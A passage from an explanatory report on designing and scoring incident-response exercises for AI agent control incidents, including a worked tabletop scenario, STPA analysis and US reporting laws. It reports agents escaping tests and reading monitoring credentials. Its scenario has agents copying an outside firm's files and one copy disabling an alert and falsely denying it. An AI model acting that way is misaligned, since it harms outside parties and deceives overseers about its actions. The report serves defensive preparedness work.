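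The recommendation itself is only one sentence long. It doesn't specify how often to hold drills, who should take part or what would count as a good performance. Several related recommendations would make an exercise more useful:

- **Severity scores.** Companies should set criteria in advance for how serious an incident or near miss is. Participants could then argue about the criteria in an exercise rather than during an emergency. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now two companies might score the same event differently.
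- **Reports from outsiders.** Companies should have a channel through which affected organisations can reach them, and an exercise could test it.
- **Independent evaluators.** Companies should work with external auditors and evaluators. The agencies want them to assess companies' controls and monitoring, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. They could also observe exercises, and they would have less reason than employees to overlook an embarrassing failure.
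- **Shutdown policies.** Companies should decide in advance when to take a model or test offline. Johnson reports that the agencies also want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks.

Involving executives could slow the response if engineers have to wait for one before stopping an agent. Involving them makes more sense for restarts, when there is usually time to think, and for pausing a whole project. An unannounced weekend exercise would show how long it takes to reach the executive and whether anyone else feels able to act in the meantime.

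In a press release, NSA (2026) strongly encouraged organisations to adopt the voluntary guidance and expected those that did to be better prepared to recognise, contain and report incidents. This is reasonable, but the release cites no evidence that drills have had this effect. NSA also describes control incidents there as actions with "real-world impacts", whereas the guidance includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company. A company that relied on the press release might therefore rehearse too narrow a range of incidents.

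Companies may underinvest in joint exercises if the decision is left to them. Mengesha argues that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing incidents and neglect how organisations would coordinate if prevention failed. One reason is that the benefits of better coordination are spread widely, beyond whoever pays for it. If OpenAI had spent a week on an exercise with companies that host AI models, for instance, much of the benefit might have gone to Hugging Face. Mengesha proposes that organisations exchange their plans in advance, including how they would turn a warning into a decision. A tabletop exercise would be a natural way to do this.

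In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations ranked ways to improve AI security. Incident-response frameworks and playbooks did not make the top ten for importance but came third for cost-effectiveness, apparently because the experts thought they were cheap. The ranking is informed opinion, and it concerns writing playbooks rather than practising them.

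The agencies have not settled all the questions that a playbook would need to answer. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. The future work it identified includes clarifying what the companies that develop, deploy and use an AI system are each responsible for. US standards for AI companies' internal controls are due in January 2027, and under them companies could be more strongly expected to follow some of the advice that is now voluntary.

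### Foresight games

Some of the best-known AI exercises are foresight games, which explore what might happen as AI becomes more powerful. They can look like tabletop exercises, but players often play a government or a rival company, and there may be no existing plan to test.

RAND, an American research organisation, has run a series of exercises called "Day After Artificial General Intelligence", a term that usually means AI able to match people at most intellectual work. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports on a scenario about a robot insurgency. They call it an after-action report, but its purpose is to inform public policy, so a useful outcome might be an idea for a new law rather than a corrected contact list.

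In Intelligence Rising, players act for governments and AI companies that compete to develop advanced AI. Facilitators who had overseen 43 games reported in 2024 that races between developers tended to be destabilising, and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used about 25 tabletop exercises to inform *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid AI progress.

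These results are useful for generating ideas but weak evidence about the future. The designers choose the rules, and if the rules reward speed, players will race. Players also know that their gambles won't hurt anyone. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising were describing patterns in their own game, and real governments might behave differently.

A foresight game can still lead to better preparation if somebody uses it to write a plan, as officials did with Hurricane Pam. A government team might play through a robot insurgency and realise that nobody knows which department would take charge. The team would then need to assign the job and hold a response exercise to test the arrangement.

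### Has an AI exercise improved a real response?

No published study appears to follow participants in an AI exercise into a later real incident. CISA's page on its exercises and the 2026 incident reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI report no such follow-up. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had held a drill but did not ask whether it had helped.

OpenAI is the closest thing to a before-and-after case, because it took part in CISA's exercise in 2024 and had a serious incident in 2026. OpenAI was slow to detect the incident, but this does not show that the exercise failed. Two years had passed, the exercise simulated a cyberattack involving an AI system rather than an agent escaping from a test, and the people OpenAI sent may have had no part in the later response. For the same reasons, a good response would have been weak evidence that the exercise helped.

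## Designing scenarios for incidents caused by AI agents

No published study appears to compare designs for AI-incident exercises, so designers have to combine research on other emergencies, records of real incidents and their own judgement. Some of the resulting rules have much better support than others.

### Design rules and their support

| Rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| Use drills for stopping agents and revoking credentials | Studies of maternity training; judgement that they apply to AI |
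| Use tabletop exercises to settle decision rights | Incident records |
| Use functional exercises to time the whole response | Incident records |
| Choose one main aim and no more than two objectives | Studies, but weak ones |
| Use the staff who would really be on call | Incident records and weak studies |
| Begin with ambiguous information | Incident records and weak studies |
| Ask for specific decisions with time limits | Weak studies |
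| Start some exercises without notice | Judgement |
| Vary the scenario | Judgement |

The "weak studies" are those that Chambers and colleagues reviewed, from which they drew only qualitative findings.

An exercise's purpose should determine its format. A discussion can reveal that two managers each believe they have the final say over a model run. A drill that begins with an order to stop can't show how long the company takes to give that order. Measuring that delay requires a functional exercise, which includes the time staff spend waiting for a call back or looking for the right run.

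Having several aims can spoil an exercise. If an engineer gets confused, a facilitator who wants to train staff should help, but one who wants to test the plan should stay quiet and note the confusion. Most of the exercises in the review had several aims, including some whose developers recommended having just one.

Participants should come from the duty rota. If a company always sends its best engineer, it will learn only how well it responds when that engineer is available. It can avoid this by picking a past weekend at random and inviting whoever was on duty. Chambers and colleagues also recommend listing the decisions in the scenario and checking that someone in the room would make each one in a real incident.

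No-notice starts suit drills and functional exercises best, because a tabletop exercise needs busy people in one room. Organisers can announce a two-week window but not the day. They should label every message as part of an exercise, or staff may later mistake a real alert for an exercise. For a tabletop exercise, organisers only need to keep the scenario secret.

Varying the scenario means changing more than the agent's name. The cause could be an outside attacker, the usual decision-maker could be on a plane, or the alert could turn out to be harmless. Perhaps one scenario in four should be a false alarm, because otherwise participants learn that every alert in an exercise is real and never have to weigh the disruption of stopping work unnecessarily.

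### How agents change the scenario

Agents can act faster than people can talk. If 120 agents each take one action every five seconds, they will take 43,200 actions during a half-hour meeting. The facilitator should therefore keep the scenario's clock running during discussions and then tell participants what the agents did. Participants may conclude that somebody needs the authority to stop a run without waiting for a meeting.

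It is harder to know when an incident is over if the agent has multiple copies. If a participant says "we stopped the agent," the facilitator should ask how many copies there were and how anyone knows that all of them have stopped.

Much of the evidence is in transcripts, the records of what each agent read, wrote and did. Staff need to know where these are and when the system deletes them. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) recommends spending the first six hours preserving evidence, before anyone settles on an explanation. Responders would save logs, record which model version was running and keep their observations separate from their interpretations. Xiyue published this early proposal to invite criticism, but the advice is sensible because an agent's written reasoning can tempt responders to guess at its motives, and Anthropic had to correct its first explanation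 of its own incidents.

The agents may also have harmed an outside company, which might notice before the developer does. The outside company's logs can be valuable because the agents may not have been able to alter them.

The developer's monitoring may be less trustworthy when an AI agent causes the incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool. A scenario can present this problem by giving participants two sources that disagree. If responders use an AI model to search the transcripts, the facilitator should ask whether that model is the one under investigation.

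A script should describe only symptoms, such as unusual traffic or a missing log, not methods an agent could use to escape. Responders see symptoms first in a real incident, and a script that explained a working method would be a security risk if someone forwarded it.

### Finding scenarios with hazard analysis

The easiest scenario to write is a copy of the last incident. Engineers in aviation and other high-risk industries have a more systematic way to find dangerous situations, called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It has four steps:

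1. List the losses to avoid and the conditions that could cause them.
2. Map who or what controls each part of the system, which commands they give and what information they get back.
3. For each command, ask how it could cause harm.
4. Work out what could lead to each of those failures.

The third step is the most useful for writing scenarios. Analysts ask what would happen if a command never came, came when it was harmful, came at the wrong time, lasted too long, or ended too soon.

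In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might leak confidential code. One command he analyzed was the developers' order to shut the agent down. The left-hand column lists the four failures he found for this command, and the right-hand column gives an illustrative scenario for each.

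| Failure | Scenario |
|---|---|
| The team doesn't shut the agent down during a leak | The on-call engineer takes the traffic for a routine backup |
| The team shuts it down when there was no leak | The traffic really is a backup, and the stop ruins a customer's project |
| The team shuts it down too late | Two managers argue for 40 minutes about who decides |
| The team keeps it shut down for too long | Engineers fix the fault on Monday, but nobody knows who may approve a restart |

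In two of the four scenarios, the company does harm by stopping the agent or keeping it stopped. People who write scenarios after a disaster are likely to forget such cases because they are thinking about an agent that was stopped too late. Asking the same questions about revoking credentials, contacting an outside company and restarting a run would bring the total to 16, enough for several years of exercises.

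Some evidence suggests that STPA finds real faults. Mylius describes a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Fixing these defects in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But that judgement was made in hindsight, and the pilot concerned reliability rather than AI agents. Mylius also argues that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, but he supports this with one example, not a trial comparing methods.

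The analysis also depends on what analysts put in it. All six losses in Mylius's example fall on the AI company, although he notes that a full analysis could include other people's losses. A developer writing scenarios should add harm to people outside the company at the first step. The developer should also include agents under test, because most of the 2026 incidents happened during tests and Mylius covers only agents in use. Even then, analysts who wrongly believe that a test environment has no internet connection will leave that connection off their map.

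### Reporting deadlines in California and New York

A scenario about a control incident should include the legal deadlines for reporting it. Two deadlines apply, one in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, and one in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

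| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Usual recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
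| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The countdown to New York's deadline can start before a company reaches a conclusion, so delaying the conclusion won't necessarily delay the deadline. Staff should write down when they learned each important fact.

Both laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The New York law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as GovBuddy's *SB 53* shows for California, but smaller frontier developers must still report.

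The laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same narrow way. It must be one of these:

- Somebody gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain dangerous behaviour by a model.
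- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

An incident in which an agent copies another company's customer files may therefore not be reportable under these laws. A company that notifies only those these laws require it to notify could meet every deadline without telling the victim. Other duties may apply, such as those under data-breach laws, and the New York law's requirements are explicitly in addition to other legal obligations.

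The victim may report the incident first, because both laws let members of the public file reports. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* already links to an online portal for filing them. In New York, the DIGIT office will oversee reporting, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law that covers incident reporting (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), so a developer subject to it should add the law's deadline to its scenario.

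### A worked scenario for a mid-sized developer

The fictional developer has 300 employees and annual revenue of $300 million. It has one model above the computing threshold and runs it partly in New York. It must report critical safety incidents but is too small to face the penalties in either law.

This tabletop exercise tests whether staff agree on who may stop and restart a run, and whether they can notify the right outsiders in time. The scenario begins early on Saturday 13 February 2027, with a public holiday on the Monday. Overnight, 120 copies of a coding agent have been working through programming problems in a test environment, where they may use the internet only to download approved software.

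| Time | Information | Who receives it | Decision required | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sat 02:10 | Traffic from the test environment is three times its usual level. The same alert was false twice last month. | Junior engineer on call | Close the alert, investigate or escalate? | Escalate now, or investigate for up to 15 minutes and escalate if the cause is still unclear. |
| Sat 02:30 | Some traffic went to an unfamiliar address. The security lead wants to stop the run. The research lead thinks the traffic is normal and says a stop would waste a week's work. | Senior engineer on call and both leads | Who decides, and does the run stop? | The person named in the plan decides within five minutes. If nobody can reach that person, the senior engineer stops the run. |
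| Sat 02:45 | The control panel shows that all 120 copies have stopped. The cloud provider's usage page shows three machines still working. | Senior engineer | Has the activity stopped? | Assume that it hasn't. Cut off the whole environment's network access, then check a source that the agents could not have changed. |
| Sat 03:00 | The system will automatically erase the test machines' disks at 03:45. | Infrastructure engineer | What should staff save, and who saves it? | Cancel the erasure. Copy transcripts, logs and version records to separate storage while colleagues continue containment. |
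| Sat 08:20 | A payroll company emails the public support address. It says the developer's server logged in to its system at 01:50 and copied customer files. | Weekend support worker | Who replies, when, and what do they say? | A named person checks the contact details and calls within an hour, shares the known facts, admits what is unknown and asks the company to keep its logs. |
| Sat 09:30 | A transcript shows that one copy switched off a monitoring alert and then reported that it had changed nothing. A researcher thinks this was an honest mistake. | Security lead and lawyer | Must the developer report this, and by when? | Record the time and plan to report to New York by Tuesday 09:30 and California by 28 February, unless the lawyer gives written reasons why the laws don't apply. |
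| Sun 15:00 | The research lead wants to restart on Monday because engineers have blocked the unfamiliar address. Nobody knows how the agents reached it. | Executive who approves restarts | Restart, wait or run a smaller test? | Wait until engineers have found and closed the route and tested the monitoring, or run a small test with no network connection at all. |
| Tue 08:30 | A journalist asks whether the agents "went rogue". Staff still disagree about the alert that one of them switched off. | Executive, lawyer and communications lead | What should the developer report and publish now? | Unless the lawyer has ruled out a duty to report, file by 09:30 and separate facts from interpretation. Give the journalist confirmed facts without guessing at motives. |

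The junior engineer should answer the first question before anyone senior speaks. Chambers and colleagues write that some participants are less comfortable making mistakes in front of certain colleagues. If the security lead has already said "I'd escalate that", the organisers won't learn what the engineer would have done alone at 2 am.

The dispute at 02:30 works only if both sides have a reasonable case. The research lead should know what a wasted week would cost and argue seriously for continuing. If participants have already stopped the run, the research lead can demand an immediate restart, which raises the same question about authority. If they let the run continue, the 02:45 message becomes a second alert about the same address.

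The agents reached the payroll company at 01:50, before the first alert, so the company's email makes sense whatever participants do. If a good decision could prevent the next inject, the facilitator would be under pressure to overrule it.

Xiyue's outline would be too slow for the payroll company because it leaves decisions about warning the people affected until the second day. The company could make better use of Xiyue's suggestion that technical experts establish what happened while someone else with clear authority decides what risk to accept. Xiyue has government officials in mind, but on Sunday afternoon the same division of roles could stop the research lead from both judging the fix and approving the restart.

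It is not clear whether the laws require the company to report the incident in the 09:30 message. Switching off an alert and denying it could be the sort of deception the laws describe, and the test was not designed to provoke it. But participants would also have to decide whether it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Both laws allow a developer to amend its report later, which makes it easier to report before everyone agrees. The 72 hours run out on Tuesday morning after a holiday weekend, so a company that waits for its lawyers to return to the office will have very little time.

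The eight injects would take two hours at 15 minutes each, plus about 45 minutes for a debrief. Most of the exercises in the review by Chambers and colleagues lasted at least half a day. A company with more time could spend it on the decisions about the stop, the report and the restart, which are the most likely to cause disagreement. It should also replace the job titles and systems with its own. The time limits in the answers are judgements, and organisers should settle them before the exercise to score it fairly.

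### A timed drill to go with it

The developer should pair the tabletop exercise with a drill in stopping an agent's run. The drill needs a copy of the system that runs the agents, with the same control panel, permissions and monitoring but no customer data.

An organiser starts 120 programs that stand in for copies of an agent and do nothing except send a signal every few seconds. If real agents could start copies at a second cloud provider, some of the programs should run there too. On an unannounced day, the organiser pages the on-call engineer, labels the message as a drill and orders the engineer to stop every copy. Another engineer watches for real alerts during the drill.

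The organiser records when the first program stopped, when the last one stopped and when the engineer announced that the job was done. An engineer who takes 12 minutes to stop all 120 programs has done better than one who announces success after six minutes with three still running, because the second engineer's false belief about the system could lead colleagues to stand down too early. The slower engineer may still need practice or better tools.

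Revoking credentials is worth practising in a separate drill on another day. The organiser gives the dummy programs a set of test credentials, asks the engineer to revoke them all, and then tries each one to check that it no longer works.

The company should hold the stopping drill before the tabletop exercise, so that the facilitator can use the measured time in the scenario. If the drill took 25 minutes, the stop in the scenario should also take 25 minutes, and the facilitator should tell participants what the agents did before the stop was complete.

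A later functional exercise can start with the alert instead of an order to stop. Suppose the last copy stops 70 minutes after the alert. If stopping the copies still takes about 25 minutes, staff spent the other 45 understanding the alert, reaching people and deciding what to do, and faster shutdown software would not shorten that time.

A copy can differ from the real system in ways that matter, for example if somebody updates one and forgets the other. The company could check for such differences by occasionally stopping one of its researchers' cheap real runs, choosing one whose loss would do little harm to their research.

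### Can a script prepare people for surprises?

Critics object that a scripted scenario can include only what its writers thought of. *AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) lists predictability among five common weaknesses of cybersecurity tabletop exercises, on the grounds that fixed scripts reduce realism and urgency. Participants may also learn the script and come to expect, for example, a complaint from an outside company around the fifth message.

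One reply is that companies can train people to fill flexible roles. In a control incident, somebody has to make decisions, save evidence and talk to outsiders, and somebody should look for reasons the current explanation might be wrong. These jobs exist whatever the agents have done. Staff could swap roles between exercises, and the facilitator could remove one person halfway through an exercise by announcing that their phone has died.

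Some indirect evidence supports this approach. One study that Chambers and colleagues reviewed drew lessons from 31 tabletop exercises and recommended designing exercises around recurring problems, such as unclear responsibilities, rather than particular scenarios. The Co-op's general counsel gave similar advice after the 2025 cyberattack. But neither compared teams trained in flexible roles with teams that had followed a script, so the case for it rests mainly on judgement.

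People who swap roles in exercises get less practice at each one. For a technical task such as revoking credentials, the added flexibility isn't worth the lost practice. The company should keep that procedure the same every time and vary the situation around it. Flexible roles also can't help if nobody receives an alert.

Organisers can also make the script less rigid. Somebody who knows the company's systems could decide the consequences of each choice during the exercise, instead of reading out the next message whatever the participants do. This is more realistic but makes sessions harder to compare.

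AI models could provide variety more cheaply. In AgentBnB, one person and several AI teammates play a browser version of a card game about responding to cyberattacks. The software draws four hidden stages of an attack at random, so players can't memorise the order. Players choose procedures to uncover each stage and succeed if they roll 11 or more on a 20-sided die, so without bonuses even a good choice fails half the time. This may teach players to have a second plan, but the game can't show whether their company's real procedure works.

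Only four graduate students took part in the pilot. They were more inclined to use the AI version than the physical cards, but the knowledge quiz was too easy to show whether they had learned anything.

In a developer's own exercise, an AI model would probably be more useful playing an outsider, such as the worried payroll company or the journalist, than playing a teammate. As an outsider, it could respond to what participants say. An AI teammate might do work that the on-call engineer needs to practise, or give bad advice. In earlier research that Anwar and Liu describe, teams made up entirely of AI agents uncovered the whole attack in at most 36% of games. Newer models would probably do better, but any model could still invent a detail that contradicts the scenario. The facilitator should give the model a short list of facts, tell it to say "I don't know" about everything else, and keep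 it away from the company's real systems.

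## Scoring performance in an exercise

Evaluators can compare a team's performance in an exercise with a standard, with its earlier performance or with its response to a real incident. Suppose that in an exercise, an AI company's engineers take 25 minutes to stop every copy of an agent. That is too slow if the company's limit is 15 minutes, but an improvement if they took 40 minutes last year. If they then need 90 minutes in a real incident, the exercise was probably too easy.

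Organisers need a reason for each standard they set. A 15-minute limit, for example, is arbitrary unless somebody has considered how much harm an agent could do in that time. Organisers who want to compare a team with its past performance need tasks of similar difficulty. If they also want to compare an exercise with a real incident, they need measures they can calculate from ordinary logs and messages, because no evaluator will be observing the real incident.

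### The Homeland Security rating scale

Evaluators who follow HSEEP, the US federal exercise doctrine, use a form that lists the exercise's targets and the critical tasks for each. They record what they observe and give each target one of four ratings, which HSEEP's *Exercise Evaluation Guide* (2013) defines roughly as follows.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P: performed without challenges | Players achieved the objective without disrupting other work, adding safety risks or breaking plans or laws |
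| S: performed with some challenges | The same, but somebody identified a way to be more effective or efficient |
| M: performed with major challenges | Players achieved the objective but disrupted other work, added safety risks or broke plans or laws |
| U: unable to be performed | Players did not achieve the objective |

Organisations still use the scale. The Transportation Research Board's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2026), a form for airports, has the same four ratings.

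The M rating is useful for AI incidents because it records mistakes that a simple pass mark wouldn't show. For example, a team would get an M if it stopped an agent in time but wiped the agent's logs, against the company's plan.

The distinction between P and S is much less reliable because it depends on whether anyone spots a possible improvement. An observant evaluator will therefore give lower ratings than an inattentive one for the same performance. The U rating is too broad. If the target is to stop an agent within 15 minutes, a team that takes 16 minutes gets the same rating as a team that never stops it. Evaluators can solve this problem by recording the time as well as the rating.

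According to HSEEP's *Collecting Data Using Exercise Evaluation Guides*, evaluators rate each target, then choose one overall rating based on all of them. In a discussion exercise, they observe how participants say they would complete each task. A P rating from a tabletop exercise therefore means the team described a good response, so it isn't comparable with a P from a functional exercise.

### The nuclear industry's percentage

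The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a more objective score for emergency decisions at nuclear power plants. In an emergency, a plant's staff must classify how serious it is and notify the state or local authorities. In the worst cases they must also recommend protective actions, such as evacuation, and notify the authorities of those. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the formula:

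Score = (timely and accurate decisions and notifications ÷ all opportunities to make them) × 100

The score covers the previous eight quarters and includes drills, exercises and real emergencies. A plant is "green" at 90% or above. Below 90% it becomes "white" and may face more oversight. Below 70% it becomes "yellow" and the NRC takes specific action.

The detailed rules come from guidance by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association. "Timely" usually means within 15 minutes. Several of the rules in NEI (2013) make the score harder to manipulate:

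- Plants must say in advance which drills will count, and they can't remove a result because staff did badly.
- If a controller prompts somebody to make the right decision, the decision counts as a failure.
- Declaring an emergency when the plant has not met any of the criteria for one also counts as a failure.

In the guidance's worked example, staff succeed at 75 of 84 opportunities over two years, a score of 89.3%. The plant is therefore rated white, but one more success would have made it green.

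NRC chose the 90% threshold by a rough method. Its staff looked at inspection reports from 1994 to 1997, assumed each exercise had ten opportunities, and counted each one as a success unless inspectors had reported a problem. They estimated 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of about 96%. They then took the square root of the success rate as the standard deviation (9.7 points), subtracted it from the success rate to get about 87%, and rounded up to 90%.

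NRC acknowledges that this calculation may not be rigorous. The usual formula gives a standard deviation of only about 1.7 points for a plant with 120 independent opportunities, the number NRC expected over two years. An average plant would therefore almost never fall below 90% by chance. A white rating is a serious warning, but a plant can become noticeably worse than average without getting one.

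Including real emergencies in the score is sensible, but drills can outnumber them so heavily that failures in a real emergency have little effect. Suppose a plant succeeds at 111 of 116 opportunities in drills and then fails at all four in a real emergency. Its score falls from 95.7% to 92.5%, which is still green. NRC also inspects the response to every real event, so it can notice such a failure without relying on the score. An AI company should likewise report real incidents separately from exercises.

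The indicator also leaves out some failures of detection. An emergency doesn't count if staff discover it only after it has ended and no indication of it was available to the operator at the time. This is fair to the operator, but an AI company that copied the rule would leave out incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, during which OpenAI received no alert.

There is little evidence that the score predicts performance in real emergencies. When NRC tested the indicator on data from 70 plants, the plants it picked out were generally already known to have deteriorating emergency preparedness. This shows that the indicator agreed with earlier assessments, but not that it matched how plants performed in an emergency.

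The colour ratings may also no longer distinguish between plants. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) states that every indicator rated worse than green from 2015 to 2024 involved disturbances in plant operation. This implies that no plant fell below 90% on the drill indicator in those ten years. Plants may have become very good at these decisions, or their drills may have become too familiar.

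A percentage suits an AI company less well because it will have fewer decisions to count. With 20 scored decisions a year, a team that gets 90% right in the long run would score below 90% about a third of the time by chance. Counting failures is simpler. A draft industry proposal, NEI's *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023), would count how often a plant missed each objective in two years. One miss would still be rated green, and two would be rated yellow. Extra successes can't cancel out a failure under this system, but a company that holds more exercises has more chances to fail, which could discourage it from holding them.

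### Whether two evaluators would give the same score

Some scores depend on who the evaluator is. A company can check this by having two evaluators score the same exercise separately, but the share of items they agree on is misleading. If nearly everything goes well, two evaluators could tick "met" for almost every item without looking and still agree on most of them.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

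Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two evaluators judge 40 items. They agree on 34, and each marks 80% of the items as met. The observed agreement is 34 ÷ 40 = 0.85. If each had chosen that 80% at random, they would both have marked an item as met 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and as not met 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53.

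The raw 85% agreement is misleadingly high because the evaluators mostly agreed about successes. Each found eight failures, but only five were the same, so they disagreed about six of the 11 items that at least one of them had flagged. The company would get a rather different list of things to fix from each evaluator.

Kappa can be low even when evaluators agree on most items. If each evaluator finds only two failures among the 40 items, and they are different failures, the evaluators agree 90% of the time but kappa is slightly below zero. A company should therefore also look at which items the evaluators disagreed on. It can often fix the disagreement by replacing a vague item, such as "communicated well", with one that both evaluators can check, such as "called the affected company within an hour". A high kappa also doesn't prove that the evaluators are right, because both may have missed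 the same mistake.

It is hard to get raters to agree very closely on complex judgements. In one study, three people classified emails from cybersecurity exercises by the kind of thinking they required, from simple acknowledgement to creating something new (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026, *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*). The coders worked from written definitions and examples, but agreement between each pair (kappa) ranged from 0.56 to 0.68. Borchers and colleagues write that researchers in related work commonly accept values of around 0.6.

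### What predicted success in cyber exercises

The same study examined what distinguishes teams that complete the tasks in an exercise from those that don't. It covered 76 participants in 23 teams, mostly university and vocational students, across five exercises in the Czech Republic and Estonia. Teams had about 90 minutes to deal with simulated incidents on a web platform, which recorded their emails and actions. Success meant reaching a milestone, such as blocking a suspicious address.

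Borchers and colleagues compared the kind of thinking each milestone required with the most demanding kind found in the team's emails. They scored the mismatch from 0 (none) to 2 (large). Each extra point of mismatch cut the odds of success by about 35% (odds ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.90). Once they accounted for the mismatch, they found no clear link between success and how demanding the thinking in the emails was.

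The result fits common sense, because replying "Thanks for the info" does not help a team decide whether to notify the authorities. But the mismatch and the level of thinking together explained only about 4% of the variation in success. The researchers also gave the maximum mismatch score to milestones with no emails, a fifth of the total, so the measure reflects both the quality of a team's messages and whether it sent any.

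The researchers then tested how well statistical models could identify successful attempts, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Models using only categories of thinking scored 0.54. Those using the text of emails and logs scored 0.73, as did those using simple measures of activity, such as elapsed time and the number of actions. Combining the text with the activity measures raised the score to about 0.80. This gives companies a reason to keep an exercise's messages and logs instead of relying only on evaluators' categories. But the models used records from the same part of the exercise as the milestone, so they may partly have been detecting success as it happened. The study also can't show that teams with good scores would handle a real incident better.

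Software can reduce the work of scoring. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) describes 25 exercises with 743 trainees on the same platform, which records how long each team takes to reach a milestone. AI models can also grade written messages. In *Assessment in Team Problem-Solving Exercises in Computing Education* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o's scores often differed from instructors' scores, while the newer GPT-5.2 had considerably lower error. An AI model could be a cheap second evaluator for emails, but somebody should still read the messages when its scores differ from the human evaluator's.

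### A score sheet for agent incidents

The sheet below suits a functional exercise based on the earlier payroll scenario. Nobody has tested it, but each measure can also be used in a real incident. The "first warning" is the first alert, staff report or outside complaint about the activity, even if nobody took it seriously.

| Measure | Definition | Source in a real incident |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise | From the first warning until a responder treats the activity as an incident | Alert logs, inboxes and incident tickets |
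| Time to order a stop | From recognition until somebody orders the agent stopped | Messages and call records |
| Time until activity has stopped | From the order until the last action by any copy of the agent | Cloud provider's logs or network logs |
| Correct severity rating | Whether the first recorded rating matches a reviewer's rating under the company's written criteria | Incident ticket |
| Evidence preserved | Items saved intact, out of a list written in advance | Stored transcripts, logs and version records |
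| Outside parties told | Parties told accurately and on time, out of all those the company should have told | Emails, call records and legal filings |
| False stops | Stops of agents that were within their limits, out of all harmless alerts investigated | Reviews of closed alerts |

If responders act on the first warning, the three times add up to the time to contain. If they dismiss a warning on Monday and recognise a second one on Thursday, the time to contain starts on Thursday, but the time to recognise includes the three lost days.

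The scoring sheet needs a separate line for time to detect, measured from the start of the harmful activity. In most exercises the organisers send the first alert themselves, so evaluators should leave this line blank unless the exercise tests the real monitoring. In a real incident, investigators may have to work out the start time from transcripts weeks later.

The reviewer should rate severity using only the information that responders had when they made their first rating, because hindsight could distort the result. The deadline for telling an outside company should run from when staff had enough information to identify it. The total should still include victims that the company discovered late. Otherwise, the company could improve its score by not looking for them.

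A scorer could fill in little of this sheet from OpenAI's public timeline for 19 July, because it doesn't show when responders recognised the problem, when somebody ordered a stop or when the last run ended.

### A filled-in example

All the numbers in this table are invented. They describe one company's functional exercises in March and September and a real incident in November.

| Measure | Target | March exercise | September exercise | November incident |
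|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recognise | 15 min | 20 min | 9 min | 50 min |
| Time to order a stop | 5 min | 25 min | 6 min | 8 min |
| Time until activity has stopped | 15 min | 25 min | 20 min | 32 min |
| Severity rating | Correct | Too low | Correct | Too low |
| Evidence preserved | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Outside parties told | All | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| False stops | At most 1 in 10 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 40 that quarter |

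In September the three times add up to 35 minutes, the same as the total of the targets, but only because the team recognised the incident quickly enough to offset missing the other two targets. The company should therefore keep the times separate. It also shouldn't combine the whole sheet into one number, because a fast stop could then offset a failure to tell a victim.

The company took 25 minutes to order a stop in the March exercise, six in the second exercise and eight in the real incident in November. Perhaps it decided after March who could give the order, and the change lasted. It took much longer to recognise the problem in November than in the exercises. If both exercises began with an automated alert but the real incident began with an email from an outsider, the next exercise should begin with an email.

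These are guesses from three events. The November incident may have been harder to recognise. The September team also stopped one of two harmless runs, so it may have become faster partly by becoming too ready to stop runs. Two harmless alerts are too few to tell, so the ordinary alerts in the last column are valuable.

### How scores can distort exercises

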